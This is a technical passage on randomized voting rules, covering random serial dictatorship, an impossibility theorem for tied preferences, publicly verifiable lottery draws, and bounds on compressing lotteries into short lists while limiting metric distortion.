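- The fourth likes b and c best, then a, then d.

Random serial dictatorship picks a and b with probability 7/24 each, and c and d with probability 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b also gives every voter a 50% chance of a favourite, and it removes the third and fourth voters' 5/24 chance of getting their worst option. By stochastic dominance, the coin toss is therefore at least as good for every voter and better for those two.

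Brandl and colleagues prove that when voters can rank options as tied, and there are at least four options and four voters, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can both avoid such waste and meet even the weaker honesty condition. They found the proof with a program that checked 47 sets of preferences, then verified it with a separate proof checker. Random serial dictatorship meets every condition except avoiding waste, and maximal lotteries meet every condition except honesty.

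### A draw that people can check

Voters may suspect that a developer has rigged a draw with probabilities such as 48.5%, 26.2% and 25.3%. A draw with equal chances from a published list is easier to understand and run. For the cycle's maximal lottery, the list could contain option a five times, b twice and c three times, and the developer could roll a ten-sided die in public. Random dictatorship already works this way, because it draws from the list of first choices on the ballots.

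Other lotteries need rounding. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* left open how long a list has to be to bring metric distortion below 3. Jia and Peng (2026) show in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* that 164 entries are enough for any number of voters and options.

Their main theorem covers any lottery with metric distortion ρ in which every possible outcome, chosen for certain, would have a distortion of at most H. Some list of K entries then has a distortion of at most

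$$\rho+(H+1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8K}}$$

The square root bounds the average error from replacing a lottery with a list of K random draws from it. At least one such list has an error no larger than the average, so the developer can search for it and use chance only for the final pick. For a maximal lottery, H is at most 8.1, and a list of 100 draws keeps the distortion below 3.6.

The limit on H matters because a lottery can give a terrible option a one-in-a-million chance, but a list of 100 has to give it either nothing or at least 1%. The veto lottery can include such options, so Jia and Peng first remove those that drop out early in the veto process. Starting from the half-veto, half-maximal mixture, whose distortion is 2.5, they get a distortion of at most 2.79 with a list of 802 entries and 2.62 with 10,000. Lotteries with unrestricted probabilities now reach 2.1248, but applying the theorem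 to them requires a bound on how bad each outcome can be. A list of two entries can't guarantee anything below 7/3, and researchers don't know whether two are enough to get below 3.

These results cover the average distance between voters and the chosen option in a metric space. Drawing from a list of 100 doesn't preserve proportional chances, because a group with 0.3% of the votes gets either no chance or at least a 1% chance. Under the unit-sum assumption, Ebadian and colleagues replace the random committee in the Stable Lottery Rule with a fixed one that the developer can publish. The distortion is still of order √m, but the proof gives a larger constant, and half the time the option is still drawn from the full list.
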